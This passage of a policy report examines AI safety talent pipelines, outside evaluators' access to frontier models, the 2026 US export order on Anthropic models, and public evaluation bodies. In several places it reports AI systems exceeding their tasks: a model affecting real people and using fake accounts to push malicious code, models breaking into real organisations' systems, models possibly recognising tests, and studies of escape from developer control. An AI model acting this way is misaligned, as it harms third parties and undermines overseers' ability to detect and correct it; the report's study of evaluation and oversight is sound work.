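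The postings also show that few governments have been recruiting people to test models. Most public-sector jobs were in the United States and Britain, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the European Union. Outside the UK AI Security Institute, only 20 public-sector postings in three years asked for software engineers, and only 15 asked for both software engineering and research, which someone needs to build an evaluation. An evaluator in Singapore who wants to change employers without emigrating will find few openings, as Marshall's account of thin labour markets would predict. The board surely misses some jobs that governments advertise locally, especially in other languages, but it covers the jobs an internationally mobile researcher is likely to see.

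Policy jobs cluster around governments more than around developers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that people working on American policy usually have to spend time in Washington and those working on European policy in Brussels, and that some posts require citizenship or a security clearance. The European AI Office has 50 full-time-equivalent staff in the 2025 count, more than any other organisation on the governance list. A regulator can evidently draw policy specialists to a city without a frontier developer.

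### The route through Berkeley and London

Researchers usually enter the field through a fellowship, a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. In summer 2026 MATS placed 120 fellows with 100 mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, most in Berkeley and the rest in London. In one large group of projects, Anthropic runs an opening session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch ideas. Fellows try out projects for about a week, then state their preferences and start work with whoever proposed the project. They can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts were accepted.

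MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). After removing duplicates, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

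The selection formula makes entry harder for people from places with little safety research. For experimental projects, which attracted the most applicants, MATS had a language model grade each application and combined the grades as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

It then reduced the research grade according to how closely an applicant's experience matched the projects. Applicants with directly relevant experience kept the full grade, those with adjacent experience kept 85% of it and those with distant experience kept 60%. An applicant with 80 in every category would score 80 with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. Nationality is not part of the formula, and a 12-week programme has good reason to prefer people who can start quickly. But the adjustment probably favours places that already have safety researchers,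 because a capable engineer in Lagos has fewer chances to gain relevant experience than one in Berkeley. This is an individual version of the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described for firms.

MATS reports that 80% of fellows who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that alumni of other programmes may not match these results, because MATS is unusually prestigious.

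The 80% rate is also unlikely to hold for people entering now. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish technical programmes in 2026. If 80% of 2,000 stayed, the field would gain 1,600 researchers in a year. Growth of 21% on 620 FTEs would add only 130 posts, and even if that count missed three-quarters of the field, only about 520. The 80,000 Hours board carried about that many postings asking for research skills in an average year. Some fellows attend more than one programme or return to university, but many of the others will probably not find research jobs in AI safety.

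A deploying region could benefit from this surplus if its government recruited people who have spent some months in Berkeley or London and have no job offer there. The government would then need to find supervisors, who are the people the field lacks most.

### What employers look for

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the people they needed. Their main difficulty was a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so an organisation with money may still be unable to grow. Employers respond by hiring people who need little supervision.

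Employers identify such people through their own experience of working with them or the word of a colleague they trust. They give these more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A student in Jakarta may therefore have a good paper and a warm letter from a supervisor but still lack the evidence that employers in Berkeley want.

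MATS has an interest in this finding, since supplying trusted references is a large part of what its fellowship does. The interviews also produced impressions rather than measurements. But those impressions fit well with hiring from Anthropic's own fellowship, where the company recruits over a third of former fellows after watching them work for months.

According to the interviews, frontier developers have two kinds of safety job. Researchers explore new methods, while production engineers build those methods into the models that customers use. A production engineer who makes a model less likely to help with a cyberattack must avoid making it worse at ordinary programming, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS reports that this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs" and usually requires years of software engineering experience. Developers mostly fill these jobs with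 engineers who already work for them and know their systems.

The claim is probably right about each developer's own systems but too strong about the skill in general. A public institute in Brazil could run an open-weight model for civil servants and practise reducing harmful answers without making the model less useful. MATS itself recommends something similar, a shared computing cluster and a large body of code on which trainees could practise working as a team. But the institute could not learn this way how a particular developer's safeguards interact with the rest of its product. A regulator who needs to judge a developer's account of those safeguards would benefit from hiring someone who used to work on them.

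Automation may make it harder to start a new team with junior staff. Some teams at frontier developers told MATS that AI agents now build entire software features, and that senior engineers get much more from them because they notice badly designed code. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Many engineers develop the judgement that employers now want by doing junior work, so a country that hires only beginners may have trouble turning them into experts.

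### Visas and pay

Immigration rules limit who can take the usual route. MATS arranges J-1 exchange visitor visas for fellows coming to the United States. People who can't get one may be able to work from its London office, but MATS gives no visa support there. It considers remote work case by case, based mainly on the mentor's preference. Anthropic is stricter, requiring fellows to already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and to live in that country during the programme.

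Getting a permanent job can be harder still. In *Research Manager* (2026), an advertisement for staff to support its fellows, MATS says that visa sponsorship is possible but not guaranteed. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for workers outside the country to get H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. The order was to last a year unless extended. The payment would equal 56% to 77% of a year's salary for a research manager in Berkeley. A frontier developer could afford that far more easily than a small charity, so such a charge makes it harder for independent groups to recruit from abroad.

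Developers also pay more. An Anthropic fellow in the United States receives $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. According to MATS (2026), a fellow in its winter 2027 cohort will receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. These extras narrow the gap, but a researcher with both offers would probably still earn more at Anthropic.

Pay differs less between cities. MATS offers research managers $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London (about $110,000 to $169,000 at $1.30 to the pound). London has become the field's second training centre despite somewhat lower pay, so another city might not have to match Californian salaries to keep its researchers, but it would have to offer some of London's other attractions, including the choice of employers.

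Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers AI researchers in general. It finds that the United States and China are extending their lead in producing and attracting the best researchers, while the rest of Asia is rising and Europe is faltering. The US lead can grow despite the steep fall in the number of AI researchers moving there, because a country can also extend its lead by training more people at home or losing fewer of them.

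### Training researchers at home

AI Safety South Africa led a local version of the fellowship model in Cape Town, focused on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026) describes how local and foreign organisations divided the work. The South African group ran the programme with the University of Cape Town's AI initiative, using a method that the research organisation PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, had developed for its own fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation oversaw the research and provided some of the money. Two other funds also contributed, and the American company Lambda donated computing power.

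The arrangement shows that people can start a safety research programme in a deploying region without waiting for a developer to arrive. It also leaves the programme dependent on the priorities of overseas funders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. If a local university or ministry funded even two or three permanent posts, graduates would have a reason to stay when a grant ended.

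Australia and New Zealand have a more established network. *Our Fellows*, from the British fellowship ERA, includes a researcher who worked on the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship and with AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, and who completed several other training programmes. According to MATS, its head, Ryan Kidd, earned a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland and now advises AI Safety Australia and New Zealand. Australia lost a researcher when Kidd moved, but its safety community gained a contact at the centre of the field. One case can't show how often this happens, and lists of advisers leave out people who move away and lose touch.

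Foreign programmes reach only some of the people in such regions. A commenter on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, especially Britain, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical researchers. Someone in Nairobi who understands hospital procurement or African data law may be the person a local evaluation team needs, but is less likely than a programmer to train abroad.

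### When sending people abroad pays off

A government that funds training abroad will lose some of the people it sends, and a simple calculation shows how many it can afford to lose. Suppose a returning safety researcher raised the output of a local group of *n* people by 6%, as arriving top inventors did in Murata and Nakajima's tax study, and was otherwise as productive as someone who had never left. Each returner would then be worth 1 + 0.06*n* researchers, and sending people abroad would pay off if enough of them came back:

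break-even return rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.06*n*)

With 5 researchers at home, 77% of those sent abroad would have to return. With 20, the figure falls to 45%, and with 50, to 25%. A 6% gain is probably too high for someone coming home after three months, and a smaller gain would raise the required rates. The rates would be lower if returners do better work themselves because of what they learned, or if emigrants help from abroad by reviewing papers or supervising students. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a country gains more from foreign fellowships once it has a group at home for people to rejoin.

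Remote jobs could let researchers keep working with colleagues abroad without emigrating. MATS already allows fellows to work remotely during its 6-to-12-month extension, when distance matters less because they have already met their mentors in person. A researcher who returns to Accra with a Berkeley mentor and six months of funding also has time to look for a local employer. But the researcher might spend that time entirely on the mentor's research questions and train nobody nearby.

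### A labour market or knowledge in the air

Either a shared labour market or local knowledge spillovers could explain why safety researchers gather in Berkeley and London. A survey of 123 former fellows by MATS (2026) gives some evidence on which matters more. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 fellows mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

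Skills were the most common single answer, but the three answers that mainly concern finding work add up to 75. People can also learn through connections, so the division between skills and help finding work isn't exact, and alumni who are pleased with their careers were probably more likely to reply. Still, the answers are consistent with the interviews, in which employers said they relied on trusted references.

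Anthropic's rules for fellows also point to the labour market as an explanation. The company lets fellows work remotely from anywhere in the United States, Britain or Canada, so it evidently believes that a mentor in San Francisco can supervise someone in rural Saskatchewan by video call. The mentor could supervise someone in Nairobi the same way. A fellow there is ineligible because the programme requires the right to work in one of those three countries, not because of distance.

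Learning in person also matters. MATS strongly encourages fellows to attend in person because it considers daily contact with other researchers core to the programme. Employers told MATS that the scarcest skill was research taste, the ability to choose a promising problem and give up on a poor one without constant guidance. Beginners usually learn this by having an experienced researcher criticise their choices.

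Mentors are part of both explanations because they teach beginners and vouch for them to employers. A deploying region could attract some mentors for long visits, or ask mentors abroad to supervise local researchers and write the structured evaluations that MATS recommends, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. A graduate in Cape Town would then have a reference that an employer in London trusts. This would make it easier for graduates to leave, but also make a local job less risky for talented people who might otherwise never apply.

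## Access to models and the restrictions of 2026

Evaluators need the developer's permission to test a closed model. Developers grant different levels of access, and each level suits different safety questions.

| Access | What an outsider can do | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the released product with its safeguards on | Does it give local users harmful or mistaken answers? |
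| Pre-deployment testing | Query the model before release, preferably with safeguards off | What dangerous things can it do, and should the company release it? |
| Model weights | Inspect and alter the model's inner workings, and retrain it | Does it have abilities that it doesn't show? Does a proposed remedy work? |
| Training data | Search the material the model learned from | Did it learn a dangerous skill, or memorise the test? |
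| Internal records | Read logs and internal test results, and interview staff | How has it behaved inside the company, and would anyone notice if it misbehaved? |

### What evaluators can learn at each level

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model itself into three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator can only enter questions and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning the model writes first. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator retrain the model on new examples. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change everything. Most outside evaluations are still black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

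The grade matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has only a 9.5% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1,000). With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear:

P(answer) = P(first word) × P(second word, given the first) × …

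This works only for a wording the evaluator has already thought of. White-box methods depend less on guessing the right question, and Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which these methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning alone had missed.

Researchers who can use only the public product often can't tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing, and by the time they find a dangerous ability, millions of people can already use it. Testers can find out much more when the model's safeguards are switched off. In one exercise, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic has released only to approved partners, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model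 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Evaluators also need time. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK institute and the testing company Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests because they can't design new ones or repeat those that fail. A new team in a deploying region would therefore get little from a week with an unreleased model unless it had built and practised its tests beforehand.

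Evaluators can use training data to answer questions that testing can't. A model that scores well on a chemistry exam may understand chemistry or may have seen the exam in training, and evaluators can search the data for the exam. If they know which subjects a developer filtered out, and how much of that material remained, they also know where to look for dangerous skills.

Internal records show what a model has already done. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts, including one or more that recorded a fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that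 evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An outsider testing the finished model would not have learned of the January break-in, and Anthropic might have overlooked it for longer if staff had not been preparing records for METR.

Organisations that use imported models also have records of what those models do. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a business using another company's model can hold the prompts, the logs and a record of each action the model took, while an outside regulator normally sees only inputs and outputs. If a model were involved in an accident in a Dubai hospital, local investigators could use the hospital's logs to reconstruct what the model did. To find out why it did so, they might need the weights or the training data, which they would have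 to request from the developer.

### What open-weight models make possible

Anyone with enough computing power can get white-box access to an open-weight model. A team in Jakarta could train such a model to conceal a skill, then test whether colleagues can detect the deception or undo it by retraining. The team could repeat the experiment on the same model a year later, whereas a company may replace or withdraw a closed one.

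Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between Chinese and American models roughly indicates the size of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that lag at seven months on average, and Microsoft estimates it at 5.3 months. Both comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released, so open-weight models are further behind the most advanced models than these estimates indicate.

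A seven-month gap also represents more progress when models are improving faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, being seven months behind Anthropic is equivalent to being 13 months behind before October 2025 (7 × 1.9). When models from all developers are included, METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times, and the equivalent gap is about 10 months.

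Some findings from open-weight models are more likely than others to apply to stronger models. If a common training method leads an open-weight model to cheat, developers who use that method have good reason to check their own models for the same cheating. A new way of detecting deception is also worth trying on a stronger model, even if it needs adjusting. Reassuring results are the least likely to carry over. A weak model may behave well because it can't recognise a test or because it lacks the skill to break out of one, and a stronger model may be able to do both.

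Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Behaviour can change even between successive models from one company. The UK institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than the other models they tested, including newer ones. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. A study of a weaker open-weight model is unlikely to settle the question when two organisations with privileged access can't agree on it.

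### Stronger models inside the companies

In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one that its risk report calls Model 2. It was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5, although weaker in some areas. On a test of whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Most people could not use Mythos 5 either. The public version, Claude Fable 5, is the same underlying model with additional safeguards.

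For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models in a pilot study of whether AI agents might escape their developers' control. Researchers without such access can miss a new kind of misbehaviour for months, however skilled they are, because the only models that show it are still internal to a company.

### What METR learned from unpublished material

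Anthropic wrote a public version and a fuller internal version of its August risk report. In both, it argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version to assess that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do great damage. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

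Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version changed one important part of their judgement, leading them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government scientist in Singapore who read only the public report could have reached the same overall conclusion, but would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

The review was light and based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but removed nothing from it. Still, outsiders who want to judge the monitoring can't examine the withheld examples and have to rely on METR.

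A longer assessment produced a similar case. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the internal report expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

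METR had far more information this time. Between August and October it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Yet *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but learn little of what they would need to know to reach such conclusions themselves.

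Reviewers can sometimes judge a company's safety claim on evidence that isn't private. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company's argument did not support its claim of very low risk from automated research. One survey summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the claim anyway, because its own tests had since shown that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. A capable team anywhere could have run similar tests on Opus 4.6 once it was on sale.

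### Mythos Preview and Europe's agencies

The restrictions of 2026 began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release because it considered the model too good at finding security flaws. It gave the model to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations that it did not name. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported a significant leap in ability, but could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

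The rest of Europe had much less information. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that POLITICO questioned officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The talks had given the BSI some insight into how Mythos worked, but the agency had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic.

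The Decoder argues that Europe's main problem was the lack of a public body that could deal with Anthropic on equal technical terms, as the well-staffed British institute could. This is plausible, because Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice and was evidently willing to talk. But the POLITICO survey covered agencies that defend networks, while the British institute exists to test AI. The comparison therefore shows that Britain had a suitable organisation ready, but not that Anthropic turned down equally qualified testers elsewhere.

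### The export order of June

In early June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the US government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, but ten days later the government used compulsion.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that day, though its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

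Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the US government and the UK institute had helped test the safeguards before launch. This is Anthropic's account, and the government published little about the dispute.

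Two days later, the European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Access began to return in late June, first to certain US organisations, including a small group of cybersecurity firms (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 27 June 2026).

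The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on rules for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Secretary kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, so the government could influence access without issuing an order.

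### Who has gained access since

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved partners. The UK institute published its findings about the model's unsanctioned actions on 4 August.

Europe's access to models varied by company. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that this was three months after the first partners received it, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it followed five months of negotiation. An EU spokesman said in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

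ENISA's job is to protect networks, so its staff will naturally ask how attackers might use the model. Testing whether a model deceives its developers takes other skills, and other kinds of access if the evaluators need to examine the model's internals or training. ENISA's access is a gain for European security, but European alignment researchers may benefit little unless the agency works with them.

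Anthropic gave the deepest new access to METR, which is based nearby. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). A year earlier, METR had worked from internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

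### Place, nationality and trust

As written, the June order restricted access by nationality, regardless of location. It covered an Indian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters but not an American consultant in Mumbai. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. It warns that companies may have to check the nationality even of people who reach a model indirectly, through other software. Anthropic did not try to separate its customers by nationality and cut off Americans as well.

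Restricting access to models by citizenship is a problem for a government that plans to build expertise by sending people to California. A Kenyan evaluator who had moved to Berkeley would have lost access to the model despite keeping all the benefits of proximity that economists measure, including chance meetings with developers' staff.

The June order made no exception for allies. As Anthropic described it, the order applied to any foreign national, which would include British officials who had tested Fable's safeguards weeks earlier. Alliance alone doesn't explain access in April either, when the British institute got the model but the agency of Germany, also an American ally, got only conversations. Britain differed from Germany in having an experienced testing institute, London offices of the leading developers, and unusually close intelligence ties with the United States, but a single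 case can't show which of these mattered.

ENISA's experience is better evidence that testers don't need to be near developers. It is based in Greece, far from any frontier developer, and it obtained models from two American companies. However, the European Commission negotiated for it, and both companies want to keep the European market. Kenya or Vietnam could not expect the same attention, so smaller deploying regions may have to negotiate together or use the results of a body that already has access.

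Location matters more for access to internal records, because reading them now seems to involve working in the developer's office. It may also affect whether a developer trusts researchers enough to invite them in. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easily dismissed to check the company as a regulator checks a bank.

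METR is easier to fault for its ties to Anthropic than for going easy on the company. It called a major part of Anthropic's case inadequate and told readers when the company had redacted important evidence. But Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, and Gyges is right that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Evaluators from a distant country would have fewer friends at the company, which would make them more independent but probably also less likely to be given access.

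A country with no frontier developer does have one advantage as a host for evaluators, because it has no domestic developer to favour. Anthropic withheld evidence to keep it from rival developers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Companies would still worry about theft by hackers or spies, so an institute there would need very good security.

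Deeper testing may also be possible from a distance. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders use some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Through such an interface, an evaluator in Singapore could examine a closed model's internal activity without travelling to San Francisco. Developers would have to build and staff these interfaces, and a government could still order them to shut out foreign users.

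### What an 18-day interruption can show

The June order caused alarm in Europe, where some lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". It showed that the US government can cut off foreign users within hours. It is much weaker evidence on whether countries without a developer can build expertise, because people acquire and lose skills over years and the cutoff lasted 18 days. During that time, anyone who needed a model could use Anthropic's older ones, other companies' models or open-weight ones.

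The interruption also makes a poor natural experiment, because nearly everyone, including Americans, lost access at the same time, and the few American firms that got Mythos 5 back early were only days ahead. Even if the order delayed some research, the resulting papers would appear months later, alongside many it did not affect.

Fear of another order could have a larger effect than the interruption itself. A doctoral student in São Paulo may choose to study open-weight models, and a charity may hesitate to fund a project abroad that depends on a closed one. The same fear could lead governments outside the United States to pay for their own testing institutes and computing power, which would increase expertise there. Distinguishing these effects would take several years of data on who tests closed models, where they work and their citizenship.

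The wait between April and September is more informative than the 18 days, because British testers worked with Mythos Preview and then Mythos 5 before ENISA received Mythos 5, which gave them experience their European counterparts lacked. By then Anthropic also had the slightly stronger Model 2, which it had built by mid-July at the latest. Agencies can easily make up for one such delay. But if it recurs with every new model, those that get access late will keep learning about problems that others have already studied, and the lockout Cohen and Levinthal describe will become more likely.

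## Public evaluation bodies compared

Governments in all four types of region now have public evaluation bodies, which are government institutes or offices that test AI models. Britain's began only in 2023, and its testers got Mythos Preview before their European counterparts. In 2026 the American body had a much weaker public record than Britain's, although it should be the strongest if being near frontier developers mattered most.

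The American, British and European Union bodies are the best documented. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of region | Headquarters of leading developers | Large research arm of a foreign-owned developer | Mixed, with a developer in France |
| Founded | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Yearly budget | $10–15 million | About $80 million | – |
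| Staff | – | Over 100 technical staff | Over 125 in all, 36 in the unit that evaluates models |
| Pay rules | – | Can pay above standard rates | Rigid pay scales |
| Models tested | At least one Chinese model in 2026 | More than 30 | – |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with major developers | Legal powers since August 2026, mainly over models on the EU market |
| Published research | Stopped during 2026 | Test results and a report on trends | Reports on how to evaluate models |

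### Money and politics at the American centre

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Secretary then renamed it and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

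Estimates of the American centre's budget vary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which puts the British figure near $80 million. The think tank IFP gives $15 million and considers it too small for the centre's tasks. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million, and $28 million in the administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year, which would still be only about a third of the British budget. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

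The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while supporters of the change hope it will bring more money and influence.

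In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking the White House about reports of an order to stop publishing test findings. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing them by November. NIST still lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the centre can't have stopped before then. It may treat Chinese models differently, since the budget request includes money for analysing them. Part of its job is to promote American AI abroad, which gives it a reason to be more open about a foreign model's faults than an American one's.

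The centre has struggled despite sharing a country with the leading developers, so proximity doesn't guarantee a strong public evaluator. Proximity may still help, but it could hardly make up for a small budget and the loss of two directors in four months. The public record may also understate what the US government can do. According to Budd's letter, an executive order in June gave responsibilities to the National Security Agency, which has strong reasons to keep its tests secret.

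### What the British institute can test

Britain is the best available test of whether a country can build expertise in evaluating models developed elsewhere. Most of the models its institute tests come from companies in California. According to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026), the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and reached access agreements with the major developers. Many of those tests took place after release. The Decoder earlier counted at least 16 models that the institute had tested, only three of them before launch.

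In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's newest models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had designed to be hard to attack. Zero Energy has stronger security than the weakly defended network used in an older test, and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The results probably overstate how the models would do against a company watching for attacks, because there were no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

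The institute ran these tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards off, which a team limited to the public product could not have done. OpenAI gave this access to a government body thousands of miles from its headquarters, so evaluators don't need to live near a developer to run demanding tests on its models.

However, designing the tests took cybersecurity expertise as well as access to AI models. The institute developed its harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and public bodies on defending their systems. A country without an experienced cybersecurity agency would find this difficult to copy, even if it had a frontier developer.

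Zero Energy is also better evidence of skill in security testing than in alignment research. An institute could be excellent at testing whether a model can hack a bank but poor at explaining why it would try. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the minister responsible, Kyle (2025), said the new name reflected a focus on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. A government speaker quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* said in June 2026 that the institute was also looking closely at alignment.

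The same speaker said that the institute had early access because developers respected it. This is plausible, but a government has an interest in praising its own institute. Respect and access also reinforce each other, since an institute with early access to one model learns how to test the next one better. Britain may therefore still benefit from its early start, and a country that matched the institute's budget today would not automatically get the same access.

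### Pay, hiring and the London labour market

The British institute can pay above standard government rates, and it recruited prominent researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. An offer at the top of that range combines a base salary of £68,770 with a technical allowance of £76,230. Employer pension contributions, at 28.97% of the base salary, add about £20,000.

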